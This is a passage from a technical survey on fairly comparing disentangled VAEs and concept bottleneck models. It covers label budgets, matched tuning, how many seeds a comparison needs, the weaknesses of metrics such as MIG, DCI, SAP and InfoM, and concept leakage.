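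Plotting scores against the label budget takes less training than it seems to. The VAEs don't use labels in training, so researchers can train them once and refit only the readout classifier for each budget, though a larger budget may lead to a different choice of β. They have to retrain the CBM for each budget. At small budgets the results depend on which images have labels, so each budget needs several random draws of labelled images, with the same draws for every method.

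### Matching the networks and the search

Locatello and colleagues gave all the methods in their large study of VAEs the same convolutional network, optimiser, batch size and number of codes (ten). Only the objectives differed, so a better network could not explain a difference in scores. A joint CBM can share the VAEs' encoder but has no decoder, so the total number of parameters will differ. Matching the encoders matters more than matching the totals, because the encoder computes the representation that the test measures.

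The size of the representation is harder to match. The VAEs have ten codes. A CBM for 3dshapes has six outputs if its concepts are yes-or-no, or 57 if it has one for every value of every factor. Using the same size for all of them would distort at least one method, so it is better to run the VAEs at two or three sizes and see whether the ranking changes.

*ARD-VAE* (Saha, Joshi and Whitaker, 2025) starts with more codes than it needs and learns which ones to ignore. On 3dshapes it started with ten and kept 6.4 on average, while the competing methods had exactly six, the true number of factors. Saha and colleagues consider this an advantage for the competitors, because in most applications the true number is unknown. But it could also be a handicap, because if a VAE needs two codes to represent a circle of hues, a model with six has only four left for the other five factors. Without runs of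 the competitors at ten codes, a reader can't tell which effect was larger.

A new method may also use a much larger network than the methods it is compared with. In Galperin and Köthe's face experiments, the VAEs had 10.1 million parameters and the flow had 245 million, of which 178 million had any effect. The researchers checked whether code size or training time explained the flow's lead. Doubling the VAEs' codes from 32 to 64 didn't increase the number of features that reappeared across seeds, and training FactorVAE for 500 epochs instead of 300 didn't improve its results. They didn't test a VAE as large as the flow, so network size may explain part of the gap.

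The same number of training steps can also repeat each image far more often for one method than for another. With 64 images per step, a VAE trained for 100,000 steps goes through a dataset of 480,000 images about 13 times, while a CBM goes through its 800 labelled images 8,000 times and has probably memorised them by then. It is better to give each method the same maximum number of steps and stop training early when its score on the 200 reserved images stops improving.

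Each method also needs the same number of tuning trials, fixed in advance. Locatello and colleagues chose six regularisation strengths for each method before training and didn't add any after seeing the results. They concede that some methods might have done better with other values. The values can't be matched across methods, because β = 4 in β-VAE and γ = 4 in FactorVAE penalise different things. A joint CBM has at least two important settings, λ and the learning rate, so six trials cover its options more thinly than they cover β alone. Researchers can narrow both searches with values from earlier papers, as long as they do this for every method.

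Galperin and Köthe's search on faces was small and uneven. They tried eight combinations of settings for β-TCVAE, four for β-VAE and two each for FactorVAE and AnnealedVAE, a β-VAE variant that gradually increases how much information the codes can carry. FactorVAE did best of the four despite having only two combinations, but a larger search might have brought its results closer to the flow's.

### Choosing a model without hidden labels

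After the search produces several models, the researchers have to choose one. This is straightforward for the CBM, because they can compare concept and task accuracy on the 200 reserved images. They should decide in advance how to weigh the two, because a lower λ favours the task. For an unsupervised VAE, they can choose the model with the best disentanglement score only if they have labels to compute it.

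Computing a disentanglement score can take many labelled images. In the setup of Locatello and colleagues, MIG used 10,000 and DCI used 15,000, which is fifteen times the whole budget in the running example. The FactorVAE score used 15,000 batches of 64 images, with one factor held fixed in each batch. This adds up to 960,000 images, twice as many as 3dshapes contains, so the scoring procedure must reuse images. A paper that tunes β with such a score and describes the result as unsupervised omits most of the supervision it used.

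It would help if a VAE's training statistics could identify the good models, and Locatello and colleagues ran the first large test of whether they can. They trained β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE, each with six settings and 50 seeds per setting, for a total of 1,800 models per dataset. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports that the original study had over 12,000 models on seven datasets and the extended version had over 14,000 on eight.

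The choice of objective, which is what papers usually compare, explained 37% of the variance in scores, averaged over metrics and datasets. Objective and regularisation strength together explained 59%, which leaves 41% to the seed. In many cases, a lucky run with a poor setting beat an unlucky run with a good one. These percentages depend partly on the study's design, since a wider range of strengths would have raised the share explained by the settings and lowered the share left to the seed.

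The researchers then tried three ways of choosing a good model without labels from the same dataset. General rules for the regularisation strength failed because no method had a strength that worked well everywhere. Training statistics, such as the reconstruction error and the total correlation, had no consistent relationship with the disentanglement scores. One reason may be that total correlation is usually measured on the noisy codes, while people use the encoder's mean as the representation. In β-VAE and β-TCVAE, stronger regularisation made the noisy codes less dependent on one another but the means more dependent.

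*Disentanglement in Difference* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result within single training runs on dSprites. The total correlation fell during training, but MIG fluctuated and sometimes fell too.

The third approach was to find the best setting on a dataset with labels and apply it to another. Locatello and colleagues picked the best setting for one score, dataset and seed, compared a model with this setting to a randomly chosen model, and repeated this 10,000 times. The table shows how often the chosen setting did at least as well. For a setting chosen at random, the figure would be about 50%.

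| | Same dataset, new seed | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different score | 62.1% | 52.7% |

The 81.9% shows that good settings exist and carry over to new seeds. The 59.6% shows that they carry over much less well to new datasets, though they did transfer well between dSprites and a coloured version of it. Choosing β for 3dshapes by tuning on dSprites would therefore be only slightly better than guessing, and the dSprites labels would still count as labels used. The drop to 62.1% matters even for researchers with plenty of labels, because disentanglement scores often disagree. A model chosen for its MIG may not do well on DCI, so researchers should choose models using the score that the comparison reports.

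One later method, *unsupervised disentanglement ranking* (Duan et al., 2019), trains several models with different seeds and checks how well their codes match, ignoring order and sign. The reasoning is that separating the factors has essentially one solution, while mixing them has countless, so models that agree with one another are probably disentangled. The method needs no labels, and it can use the several seeds that a fair comparison already requires.

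However, runs can agree on a representation that isn't disentangled. Träuble and colleagues' VAEs typically learned a mixture of size and orientation from strongly correlated data, and a ranking by agreement would favor that mixture.

Galperin and Köthe provide more evidence of this limit, using a different measure of agreement. They tuned their VAEs on faces by counting the features that reappeared across seeds, a rare example of tuning without labels. But in two kinds of flow, choosing the model with more reproducible features would have picked the one with the lower disentanglement score, which was based on the labelled attributes of the faces. In their own flow, the stronger penalty reproduced about 121 features and scored 0.72, while the weaker one reproduced 25 and scored 1.00. In another kind of flow, the version with 8.5 reproducible features scored 0.24 and the one with 1.7 scored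 0.58.

Agreement between seeds also depends on how it is measured. About six of FactorVAE's codes correlated almost perfectly between seeds. But when Galperin and Köthe compared how the image changes as each code varies, agreement for the six best matches was only moderate to good (0.70 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1). So two models can measure the same property of a face but change the face differently when someone adjusts the code.

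The other option is to use a few labels. Locatello (2021) reports in his thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, that labels for about 0.01–0.5% of a dataset were enough to train and identify disentangled models on seven datasets, even when the labels were imprecise. For 3dshapes, that is between 48 and 2,400 images, a range that includes the running example. This is practical for anyone who can label a few hundred images, but it makes the result harder to call unsupervised, and a CBM or a semi-supervised VAE should then get the same labels.

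A small set of labels also makes the choice of setting uncertain. If a model predicts a concept correctly for 80% of 200 images, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, so two settings that differ by 2 points are practically tied. Researchers can reduce the problem by averaging each setting's score over several seeds before choosing. This also helps them choose a setting to recommend to others, since the benefit of a lucky seed doesn't carry over to a new dataset.

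### How many runs a comparison needs

One trained model's score is weak evidence of how well its method works. Testing the model on more images makes its score more precise but doesn't show how a model trained with another seed would score. The relevant sample size for comparing methods is the number of trained models.

If the scores of both methods vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, the number of runs per method needed to detect a difference δ is approximately

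$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of declaring a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With σ = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 63 runs per method. The table shows the smallest difference that a given number of runs can detect for the same σ.

| Runs per method | Smallest difference detected with 80% power |
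|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.06 |
| 63 | 0.05 |

The formula slightly underestimates the detectable difference for small samples. With five runs and an ordinary t-test, the difference is closer to 0.20. Comparing three methods in pairs also requires three tests, and keeping the overall risk of a false finding at 5% raises the number of runs needed from 63 to about 84.

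A researcher who thinks a difference of 0.05 is too small to matter can reasonably use fewer runs, provided they say beforehand which difference would matter. Five runs are enough to show a gain of 0.3, but not to show that two methods are equally good, because a real difference of 0.1 would usually go unnoticed.

Using the same draws of labelled images for every method makes the comparison more precise, because an unlucky draw affects them all. If this gives the paired scores a correlation of 0.5, the 63 runs needed drop to about 32. Using the same seed number for different methods doesn't generally have this benefit, because the same seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks with different layers.

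Reporting only the best run is a more serious error than running too few. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 50 runs lies on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five about 1.16. With a standard deviation of 0.10, a method scored by its best of 50 runs would on average beat an identical method scored by its best of five by 0.11. The same happens when one method gets more trials in the tuning search. The remedy is to use the search only to choose a setting, then train new models at that setting with fresh seeds and report all their scores.

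For the running example, a search with six settings and five seeds for each of the three methods takes 90 runs. Adding 63 fresh runs per method brings the total to 279. Locatello and colleagues needed about 2.92 years of computing on one NVIDIA P100 graphics card for their 14,000 models, or roughly 1.8 hours per model. At that rate, the 279 runs would take one card about three weeks, so computing time is a weak reason to use only five seeds on small synthetic images. It is a stronger reason for larger models. One of Galperin and Köthe's flows took almost 12 hours to train on faces, so 63 of them would occupy a card for a month.

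### What recent papers report

The three recent disentanglement papers in this section trained the competing methods themselves instead of copying published scores. All three report the MIG of β-TCVAE on 3dshapes, so readers can compare their results for the same method.

| Paper | Runs per method | How the settings of the competing methods were chosen | MIG of β-TCVAE | MIG of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
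| Saha and colleagues | 5 | shared network and optimiser, six codes | 0.40 ± 0.22 | 0.52 ± 0.25 |
| Zhang and colleagues | not stated | best disentanglement on a validation set | 0.49 ± 0.02 | 0.63 ± 0.02 |
| Galperin and Köthe | mostly 3 to 6 on faces | values from earlier papers (tuned on faces only) | 0.31 ± 0.12 | 0.17 ± 0.07 |

β-TCVAE's mean ranges from 0.31 to 0.49, and Zietlow and colleagues got 0.58 with ten seeds. The gap between the highest and lowest figure is larger than either new method's lead over β-TCVAE. Anyone who copied the competing scores from another paper could therefore make a new method look good or bad just by choosing the paper.

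The difference of 0.12 between ARD-VAE and β-TCVAE is smaller than its standard error of about 0.15. With that much variation between seeds, Saha and colleagues would have needed about 60 runs per method to detect it reliably. On dSprites, ARD-VAE has the highest MIG by only 0.02, a difference that would take about 230 runs per method to detect. Their results are compatible with either a real improvement or none. The paper's main claim, that the method finds a suitable number of codes, has much better support, because that number hardly varied between seeds.

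Zhang and colleagues report that their method, DiD, leads β-TCVAE by 0.14 with a spread of only 0.02. They don't state how many runs the spread covers, and it is about a tenth of what Saha and colleagues found for the same method and dataset. Zhang and colleagues' implementation may be more stable, or the figures may come from a few selected runs. They also chose the competing methods' settings by disentanglement on a validation set. This helps those methods, but it means the comparison used labels, although the paper presents its field as unsupervised.

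Small numbers of runs also limit comparisons in concept-learning papers. With three seeds and the CUB audit's standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, a comparison can detect differences of about 6 points or more. The audit found a far larger drop in species accuracy with small patches, but a comparison could easily miss gaps of less than 6 points between concept models.

Papers also differ in how they treat failed runs. Galperin and Köthe list every seed and note which runs diverged and which ones replaced them. Replacing a diverged run does little harm, because anyone training the model would notice the failure and start again, but papers should report the failure rate next to the score. One replacement run finished but was an outlier, with a lower likelihood and worse samples than the others, and the figure of 121 reproducible features comes from three runs that exclude it. Galperin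 and Köthe documented the exclusion, so readers can allow for it when judging the small spread of ±5 around that figure.

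## Scoring with disentanglement metrics

Two methods can have the same labels, tuning and number of runs and still change places when researchers switch to a different score. One reason is that the scores measure different properties of a representation. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, distinguish three:

- *One factor per code.* A code that changes with both wall hue and object size lacks this property. Papers call it disentanglement or modularity.
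- *One code per factor.* A model that spreads object size over two codes lacks it. Papers call it completeness or compactness.
- *Information kept.* A model that ignores orientation lacks it. Papers call it informativeness or explicitness.

A representation can have some of these properties without the others. For example, hue is circular, so a model can store its angle as a sine in one code and a cosine in another. This keeps all the information about hue and mixes no other factor into those codes, but it uses two codes for one factor. Carbonneau and colleagues consider it more important in practice for each code to capture one factor than for each factor to use one code, because many factors need more than one number. The distinction matters for 3dshapes, where three of the six factors are hues.

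The scores also differ in how they work. *Intervention-based* scores hold a factor fixed and measure how the codes vary. *Predictor-based* scores train a model to predict the factors from the codes, then measure its accuracy or examine which codes it relies on. *Information-based* scores estimate the mutual information between each code and each factor.

### How the common scores work

The FactorVAE score, from Kim and Mnih, is intervention-based:

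1. Divide each code by its standard deviation over the dataset.
2. Pick a factor, fix it at a random value, and draw a batch of images that share this value.
3. Find the code that varies least within the batch, and record it together with the fixed factor.
4. After many batches, assign each code to the factor it most often appeared with. The score is the accuracy of this rule in predicting the fixed factor.

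Random guessing among $M$ factors is right $1/M$ of the time, so on 3dshapes a useless representation scores about 0.17, not 0.

SAP (separated attribute predictability) is predictor-based. It fits a linear regression for each factor on each code separately. $S_{ij}$ is the proportion of the variance in factor $i$ that code $j$ explains, or a classification accuracy if the factor is a category. The score is the gap between the best code and the second best, averaged over the factors:

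$$\mathrm{SAP} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \big(S_{i\star} - S_{i\circ}\big).$$

MIG uses the same gap, but with mutual information $I$, divided by the entropy $H$ of the factor:

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{I(v_i;z_\star) - I(v_i;z_\circ)}{H(v_i)}.$$

The shape factor in 3dshapes has four equally common values, so its entropy is ln 4 ≈ 1.386 nats. If the best code carries 1.0 nats of information about shape and the second best carries 0.3, shape contributes (1.0 − 0.3)/1.386 = 0.505 to the average.

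DCI, which Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018, trains a predictor for each factor on all the codes together and records the importance $R_{ij}$ of code $j$ for factor $i$. For each code, it converts the importances into shares $p_{ij}$ that add up to 1 over the factors. The disentanglement of the code is

$$D_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_{ij}\log_M p_{ij}.$$

A code with importances 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for three factors has an entropy of 0.639 nats. Dividing by ln 3 gives 0.582, and subtracting that from 1 gives a disentanglement score of 0.418. The overall score is the average across codes, weighted by each code's total importance. Completeness uses the same formula with codes and factors swapped, and informativeness is measured by the predictors' errors.

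InfoMEC, from *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023), also has three parts. It starts from the mutual information between each factor and each code, divided by the factor's entropy, and ignores inactive codes. For modularity (InfoM), it takes each code's largest entry as a share of that code's total, averages these shares, and rescales the result:

$$\mathrm{InfoM} = \frac{\text{average largest share} - 1/M}{1 - 1/M}.$$

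Compactness (InfoC) applies the same calculation to each factor across the $n$ active codes, with $1/n$ in place of $1/M$. Explicitness (InfoE) measures how well a linear model predicts the factors from all active codes.

A code with shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has an InfoM of (0.8 − 0.333)/0.667 = 0.70 but a DCI score of 0.418. The two scales are therefore not interchangeable, although both run from 0 to 1 and measure the same property.

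### Representations that get the wrong score

Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, tested the scores with constructed examples. In one of them, three independent Gaussian factors with equal variance produce three thoroughly mixed codes:

$$c_1 = 0.5z_1 + 0.4z_2 + 0.5z_3,\quad c_2 = 0.4z_1 + 0.5z_2 + 0.5z_3,\quad c_3 = 0.4z_1 + 0.4z_2 + 0.6z_3.$$

When $z_1$ is fixed, the first code keeps 62% of its usual variance and the other two keep about 76%, so the first code varies least. The same holds for the other two pairs. The FactorVAE score is therefore a perfect 1, because it depends only on which code varies least, not on how much less it varies.

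SAP, by contrast, can be low even when a representation separates the factors perfectly. If each code is the fifteenth power of its own factor, SAP is 0.32 because a straight line fits the relation badly.

Sepliarskaia and colleagues' objections to DCI are weaker. They describe eleven codes, each with importance 0.8 for its own factor and 0.02 for each of the ten others, and consider the resulting score of 0.6 too low. But a fifth of each code's importance is for other factors, so this is partly a disagreement about scale. In their other example, one code captures its factor fully and a second captures almost nothing, yet DCI disentanglement is 0.957. A reader who also looked at informativeness would notice the problem.

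They conclude that MIG passes their tests, but they tested it only for one code per factor. Suppose a single code takes four levels, one for each combination of two shapes and two sizes, and all other codes are noise. This code determines both factors and no other code carries information about either, so MIG is 1, but the code's DCI disentanglement is 0.

Sepliarskaia and colleagues propose 3CharM to cover more than one property. For each code, it finds the factor the code is most informative about and measures the gap to the next factor. It then keeps the code with the largest gap for each factor. This detects the code that combines shape and size, but not unnecessary copies of a code. Carbonneau and colleagues, who list the same formula under the name DCIMIG, found that it gave a perfect score when every factor had two or four identical codes.

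Carbonneau and colleagues defined their test representations by formula, so they knew the right answer without training any model. The three representations of angles in the table never mix factors, but they use several codes for each factor. The researchers computed DCI with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and with lasso, a linear regression that pushes small weights to zero.

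| Codes for each angle | FactorVAE score | SAP | MIG | DCI disentanglement (forest) | DCI completeness (forest) | DCI completeness (lasso) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sine and cosine | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| two copies | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| four copies | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

MIG is zero for both two and four copies because it compares only the two best codes. Lasso predicts the angle from one copy and discards the others, so it doesn't detect the duplication.

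A gap-based score such as MIG also can't separate slight mixing from complete mixing. With eight factors, DCI disentanglement is 1 − ln 2/ln 8 = 0.67 for a code that depends equally on two factors, and 0 for one that depends equally on all eight. MIG is 0 in both cases if every factor has two equally good codes. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend DCI with a random forest as the best general choice, with its three parts reported separately and for each factor where possible.

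### Bins, classifiers and sample size

Codes are continuous, so information-based scores usually sort their values into bins and count how often each bin occurs with each factor value. The number of bins affects the result. Gupta and colleagues scored the same β-VAEs on dSprites with several choices:

| Bins | InfoM, β = 3 | InfoM, β = 10 | InfoC, β = 3 | InfoC, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
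| 20 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

β = 10 leads by 0.05 on compactness with 10 bins, but the lead disappears with 50. When a paper compares its own InfoM score with a published figure, a difference in the number of bins could by itself raise or lower the paper's score by 0.11.

Small samples make unrelated variables look related. For a factor with $B_v$ values and a code with $B_z$ bins, the estimated mutual information is too high by roughly $(B_v - 1)(B_z - 1)/2N$ nats, where $N$ is the number of images. For a four-valued factor and 50 bins, the error is about 0.007 nats with 10,000 images and 0.07 with 1,000. It also grows with the number of factor values, so an orientation factor with 40 values needs many more images than a shape factor with three for the same accuracy.

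Equal-width bins also cause a problem when the relation between factor and code is curved. Carbonneau and colleagues tested codes that always increased with their factors, but slowly in the middle of the range and steeply at the ends. Most images then fell into the middle bins and many scores dropped, although each code still determined its factor exactly. Bins with equal numbers of images would avoid this.

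Predictor-based scores depend on the choice of predictor. When the codes were pure noise, DCI with lasso still gave scores above 0.3 for disentanglement and completeness, because lasso left a few nonzero weights by chance, which made some codes look specialised. A random forest avoids this and can fit nonlinear relationships, but it needs careful tuning, more data and far more computing time.

Most scores need less data than researchers often use. In tests on random linear mixtures, Carbonneau and colleagues found that most scores computed from 1,000 samples were close to those from 100,000. This suggests that 1,000 labelled images can be enough for scoring, at least when the relations between factors and codes are simple.

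These choices affect which model a researcher selects. Carbonneau and colleagues trained 36 β-VAEs, with six values of β and six representation sizes, on Cars3D and SmallNORB, and ranked them by each score. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some were roughly opposite to each other. Researchers comparing models should therefore state their score, estimator and settings before training, and check whether the ranking holds under at least one other reasonable choice.

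### Matching codes to names

A CBM's outputs have names before scoring begins, whereas researchers must use labels to match a VAE's codes to factors. If a CBM's "red object" output follows shape instead, a score should count this as a mistake. Applying the matching step to the CBM would hide the mistake by renaming the output "shape".

The usual rule matches each factor to the code that is most informative about it. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, object that this can give two factors the same code. In a β-TCVAE trained on 3dshapes, the rule gave size and colour the same code. They instead use the one-to-one matching with the highest total information. Suppose code A carries 0.9 nats about colour and 0.8 about size, while code B carries 0.5 about colour and 0.1 about size. Matching colour to A and size to B gives a total of 1.0.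 Matching colour to B and size to A gives 1.3, so their method chooses this matching even though A is the most informative code for colour.

Mahon and colleagues also argue that existing scores can fall when a representation improves. In their example, one code predicts both colour and shape with 75% accuracy, and a second code is noise. If the second code changes so that it predicts shape with 70% accuracy, MIG falls from 0.19 to 0.13, because the gap for shape has narrowed. They count the change as progress, since full disentanglement now only requires removing the information about shape from the first code. The lower MIG correctly reflects that shape is spread over more codes, which makes the representation less complete, but the example shows that completeness is a poor measure of how close a model is to full disentanglement.

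Matching also makes bad representations look better. Suppose researchers use 100 labelled images to match a yes-or-no concept to one of several codes, none of which carries any information about it. Each code would predict the concept with about 50% accuracy, give or take 5 points, but the best of ten would reach about 59% by luck, and the best of 1,000 about 67%. Researchers can remove this advantage by matching the codes on one set of labelled images and scoring them on another.

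The procedure for matching codes to factors changes the score even when the model stays the same. In *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025) replaced manual matching with an automatic procedure for a method that separates factors in sequences such as videos. One version trains a classifier for each factor and checks which codes it uses. Another swaps codes between two sequences, decodes the results and checks which factor changed. Automatic matching raised one of the model's scores from 0.69 to 0.70 and another from 0.67 to 0.71. Comparisons should therefore not use automatic matching for a new method and older, manual matches for its competitors.

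### Concepts with several numbers

Some concept models use several outputs for one factor by design. On the full 3dshapes dataset, for example, the CBM of Kazhdan and colleagues would have ten outputs for each hue factor. In a perfect model, each of these outputs carries 0.325 nats about the factor. The MIG for each hue factor is therefore zero, because the best and second-best outputs are equally informative. A mediocre VAE would get a higher MIG than a perfect concept model.

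The remedy is to treat the ten outputs as one group and add up their importances before computing DCI. The same applies to a CEM's concept vectors. The groups are known in advance for both models, but not for a VAE, where finding them requires labels and another matching step.

Mutual information is hard to estimate for a whole vector. With ten bins per coordinate, a vector of 16 numbers has 10¹⁶ possible cells, far more than any dataset could fill. A more practical method is to train one classifier per factor on each group, using the same kind of classifier throughout, and compare the accuracies.

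Large representations cause related problems. Cao, Nai and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning*, compared VAEs with ten codes to BYOL, a network with 1,000 codes. BYOL learns to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same image. On SmallNORB, the metrics gave broadly consistent results for the VAEs, but BYOL did much better on the FactorVAE score and DCI than on MIG and SAP.

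Cao and colleagues attribute this to the effect of representation size on the scores. With 1,000 codes, several are likely to carry similar information about a factor, which shrinks the gap that MIG and SAP measure. A larger representation also gives a classifier more chances to find a useful code. On dSprites, a 1,000-code network with random, untrained weights scored 61.4 out of 100 on the FactorVAE metric, close to the scores of many trained VAEs.

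An alternative metric, MED, uses DCI's formula for disentanglement but replaces the predictor's importances with mutual information. A variant of MED scores only the few best codes for each factor. On dSprites, BYOL's MED score was 31 out of 100, about the same as β-VAE's 33, and rose to 54 when only the two best codes per factor counted. On 3dshapes, however, the best contrastive method reached 30 even with selected codes, while the best ten-code VAE scored 56 without selection.

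The selected-code results show that a large representation can contain a small, well-separated part. But finding that part requires labels, and choosing ten codes from 1,000 is much more likely to produce a good score by chance than using all ten codes of a small VAE.

### Information spread over several codes

A score computed from one code at a time can miss a factor that several codes represent jointly. Suppose two codes are independent coin flips, and a shape is a square when they match and a circle when they differ. Neither code alone gives any information about the shape, but together they determine it. If a third code also represents the shape, MIG scores the shape as if only that code represented it.

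To detect such cases, Mahon and colleagues match codes to factors one-to-one and compute two new scores. *Single-neuron classification* (SNC) measures how well the matched code alone predicts its factor, adjusted for chance. *Neuron knockout* (NK) measures how much accuracy a small neural network loses when it predicts the factor from all the codes except the matched one. The table gives averages over the factors of 3dshapes, in percent. PartedVAE is a more recent VAE that can train with some labels or none.

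| Model | Matched code alone (SNC) | Linear classifier, all codes | Neural network, all codes | Loss without the matched code (NK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 20 | 79 | 100 | 8 |
| FactorVAE | 17 | 65 | 98 | 17 |
| PartedVAE, no labels | 44 | 71 | 96 | 60 |
| PartedVAE, some labels | 68 | 65 | 89 | 42 |

β-VAE keeps nearly all the information about the factors, but the matched codes hold little of it that the other codes lack. Someone who adjusted only the code labelled "size" would leave most of the information about size unchanged.

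These results don't show how often codes combine as in the coin-flip example. A linear classifier on all codes does far better than the matched code, so much of the information is spread across codes in a simpler way. Hue also needs two codes if the model represents it as a circle, which lowers SNC even without mixing. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed the impurity scores OIS and NIS out of the same concern about joint information, after building an impure representation that existing metrics did not detect.

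### Averages that hide a failed factor

InfoM and InfoC measure how information is divided between codes and factors, but not how much information there is. If a code carries 67% of the information about hue and none about size, its largest share is 100%, the same as if it carried all the information about hue. Gupta and colleagues found this in β-VAEs trained on 100,000 images in which only hue and size varied. InfoM was about 0.98 for a wide range of β, but the best code for hue carried only 67% of hue's entropy, as in the comparison with FactoMap, and the next best carried 58%.

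They also evaluated a β-VAE trained on all of dSprites, using both the whole dataset and subsets in which only two factors varied. With 10 bins, InfoM was 0.82 and InfoC was 0.88 on the whole dataset. When only shape and orientation varied, InfoM was 0.47 and InfoC was 0.15. When only size and orientation varied, only one code was active, and it followed size. InfoC was undefined in this case because its formula divides by zero when there is one code, while InfoM was a misleading 0.84.

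The numbers for individual pairs are unreliable because the subsets are small. The one in which only size and orientation vary has 240 images, and the one for size and shape has 18. Codes that were inactive on the full dataset appeared to carry up to 96% of the information about size in these subsets, against at most 20% in the full data. Gupta and colleagues therefore rely only on the general pattern. The loss of orientation was also visible without splitting the data, since the overall InfoE was only 0.39 when a classifier predicted the factors. Reporting InfoE and the best code's information for each factor would have revealed the problem with little extra work.

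### A vision-language model as judge

All these scores need the true factor values, which most real videos lack. Barami and colleagues built a benchmark of six datasets (video, audio and time series) and tested six methods on it. For videos without labels, they use a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input. The model first proposes factors, such as hair colour, and lists possible values for each. It then serves as the judge, replacing the classifiers that researchers would otherwise train on labelled data.

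Researchers mainly use the judge for swap tests. They exchange the codes for one factor between two videos, decode the result, and use the judge to check whether that factor changed and the others stayed the same. Unlike MIG and DCI, this tests how a code affects an image. But it requires a decoder, so it can't be used on an ordinary CBM.

Barami and colleagues checked the judge on synthetic and real videos. In a benchmark, the judge's errors matter most when they differ between methods. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time for every method, true success rates of 80% and 70% become 74% and 66%, and the order stays the same. But one method might succeed 80% of the time and produce blurry images that the judge misreads in 20% of cases, while another succeeds 72% of the time and produces sharp images that the judge misreads in 5% of cases. The measured rates would then be 68% and about 70%,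 so the worse method would score higher.

VAEs tend to produce blurry output, so a judge with high average accuracy may still rank the methods wrongly. To test this, researchers can score every method on synthetic videos with both the true labels and the judge, then compare the two rankings.

### What a good score predicts

Researchers often justify disentanglement by its expected benefits, such as learning a new task from fewer labels. Locatello and colleagues tested this benefit in their study of 12,000 models. They trained classifiers on the codes and measured label efficiency as the accuracy with 100 labelled examples divided by the accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores were not reliably more label-efficient.

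The ratio is an imperfect measure of usefulness. A representation that gives 60% accuracy with 100 labels and 90% with 10,000 has a ratio of 0.67. One that gives 45% and 60% has a ratio of 0.75, although it is less accurate with either number of labels. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat a high MIG as evidence that a model will need fewer labels.

Mahon and colleagues tested another expected benefit, recognising new combinations of familiar factor values. They removed all images with a particular size and shape and trained a model on the rest. They then trained a small neural network to predict the factors from the model's codes, and tested it on the removed images. With β-VAE's codes, its chance-adjusted accuracy at predicting both size and shape was 15% on 3dshapes, compared with almost 100% on a random test set, and 0% on dSprites. Labels alone didn't solve the problem,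 since a fully supervised disentanglement method also scored 0% on both datasets.

The classifier may be partly responsible, because it was also trained without the missing combination and could have learned that the combination doesn't occur. Mahon and colleagues repeated the test with a linear classifier, which is less able to learn such a rule, and the results were mostly worse. This doesn't rule out the classifier as a partial cause, since linear classifiers were also much less accurate on ordinary test images.

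Across six models and three datasets, SNC had the strongest correlation with accuracy on new combinations:

| Score | All three datasets | 3dshapes only |
|---|---|---|
| SNC | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| NK | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| MIG | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| DCI completeness | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| SAP | 0.31 | 0.73 |

The correlations are based on few data points. With 18 independent results, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.64 to 0.94 for SNC and from 0.14 to 0.82 for MIG. The 3dshapes column has only six points, too few to separate SNC from MIG or completeness. Most models were close to chance on the other two datasets, so the 3dshapes results strongly influence the overall correlation.

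The evidence supports a modest link between disentanglement and success on new combinations, but no disentanglement score is yet reliable enough to replace testing on those combinations.

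## Measuring impurity and leakage in concept representations

Two concept models can make the same predictions and still store different information in their concept scores. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) compares two CBMs trained on 3dshapes, one with a weight of λ = 0.1 on the concept error and the other with λ = 0.01. Both predicted the concepts and the class with an accuracy that rounds to 100%. When the true concepts replaced the predicted ones, task accuracy fell to about 33% for the λ = 0.01 model but did not fall for the λ = 0.1 model. The label predictor of the λ = 0.01 model had relied on information in the scores besides the concepts.

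### How a correct score can encode another concept

Suppose a CBM gives red spheres a score of 0.97 for "red" and other red objects a score of 0.93. Both scores are above 0.5, so both count as correct. But the label predictor receives the scores themselves and can use the difference to tell spheres from other shapes. A user who sees 0.93 would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model is slightly less sure of the colour.

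Joint training does little to discourage this. The usual concept error for a red object is minus the logarithm of its score, which is 0.073 for a score of 0.93 and 0.030 for 0.97. If the concept error's weight λ is 0.01, the lower score adds only about 0.0004 more to the total loss than the higher one, so even a tiny improvement in the task prediction offsets it.

### Impurity, leakage and ordinary correlation

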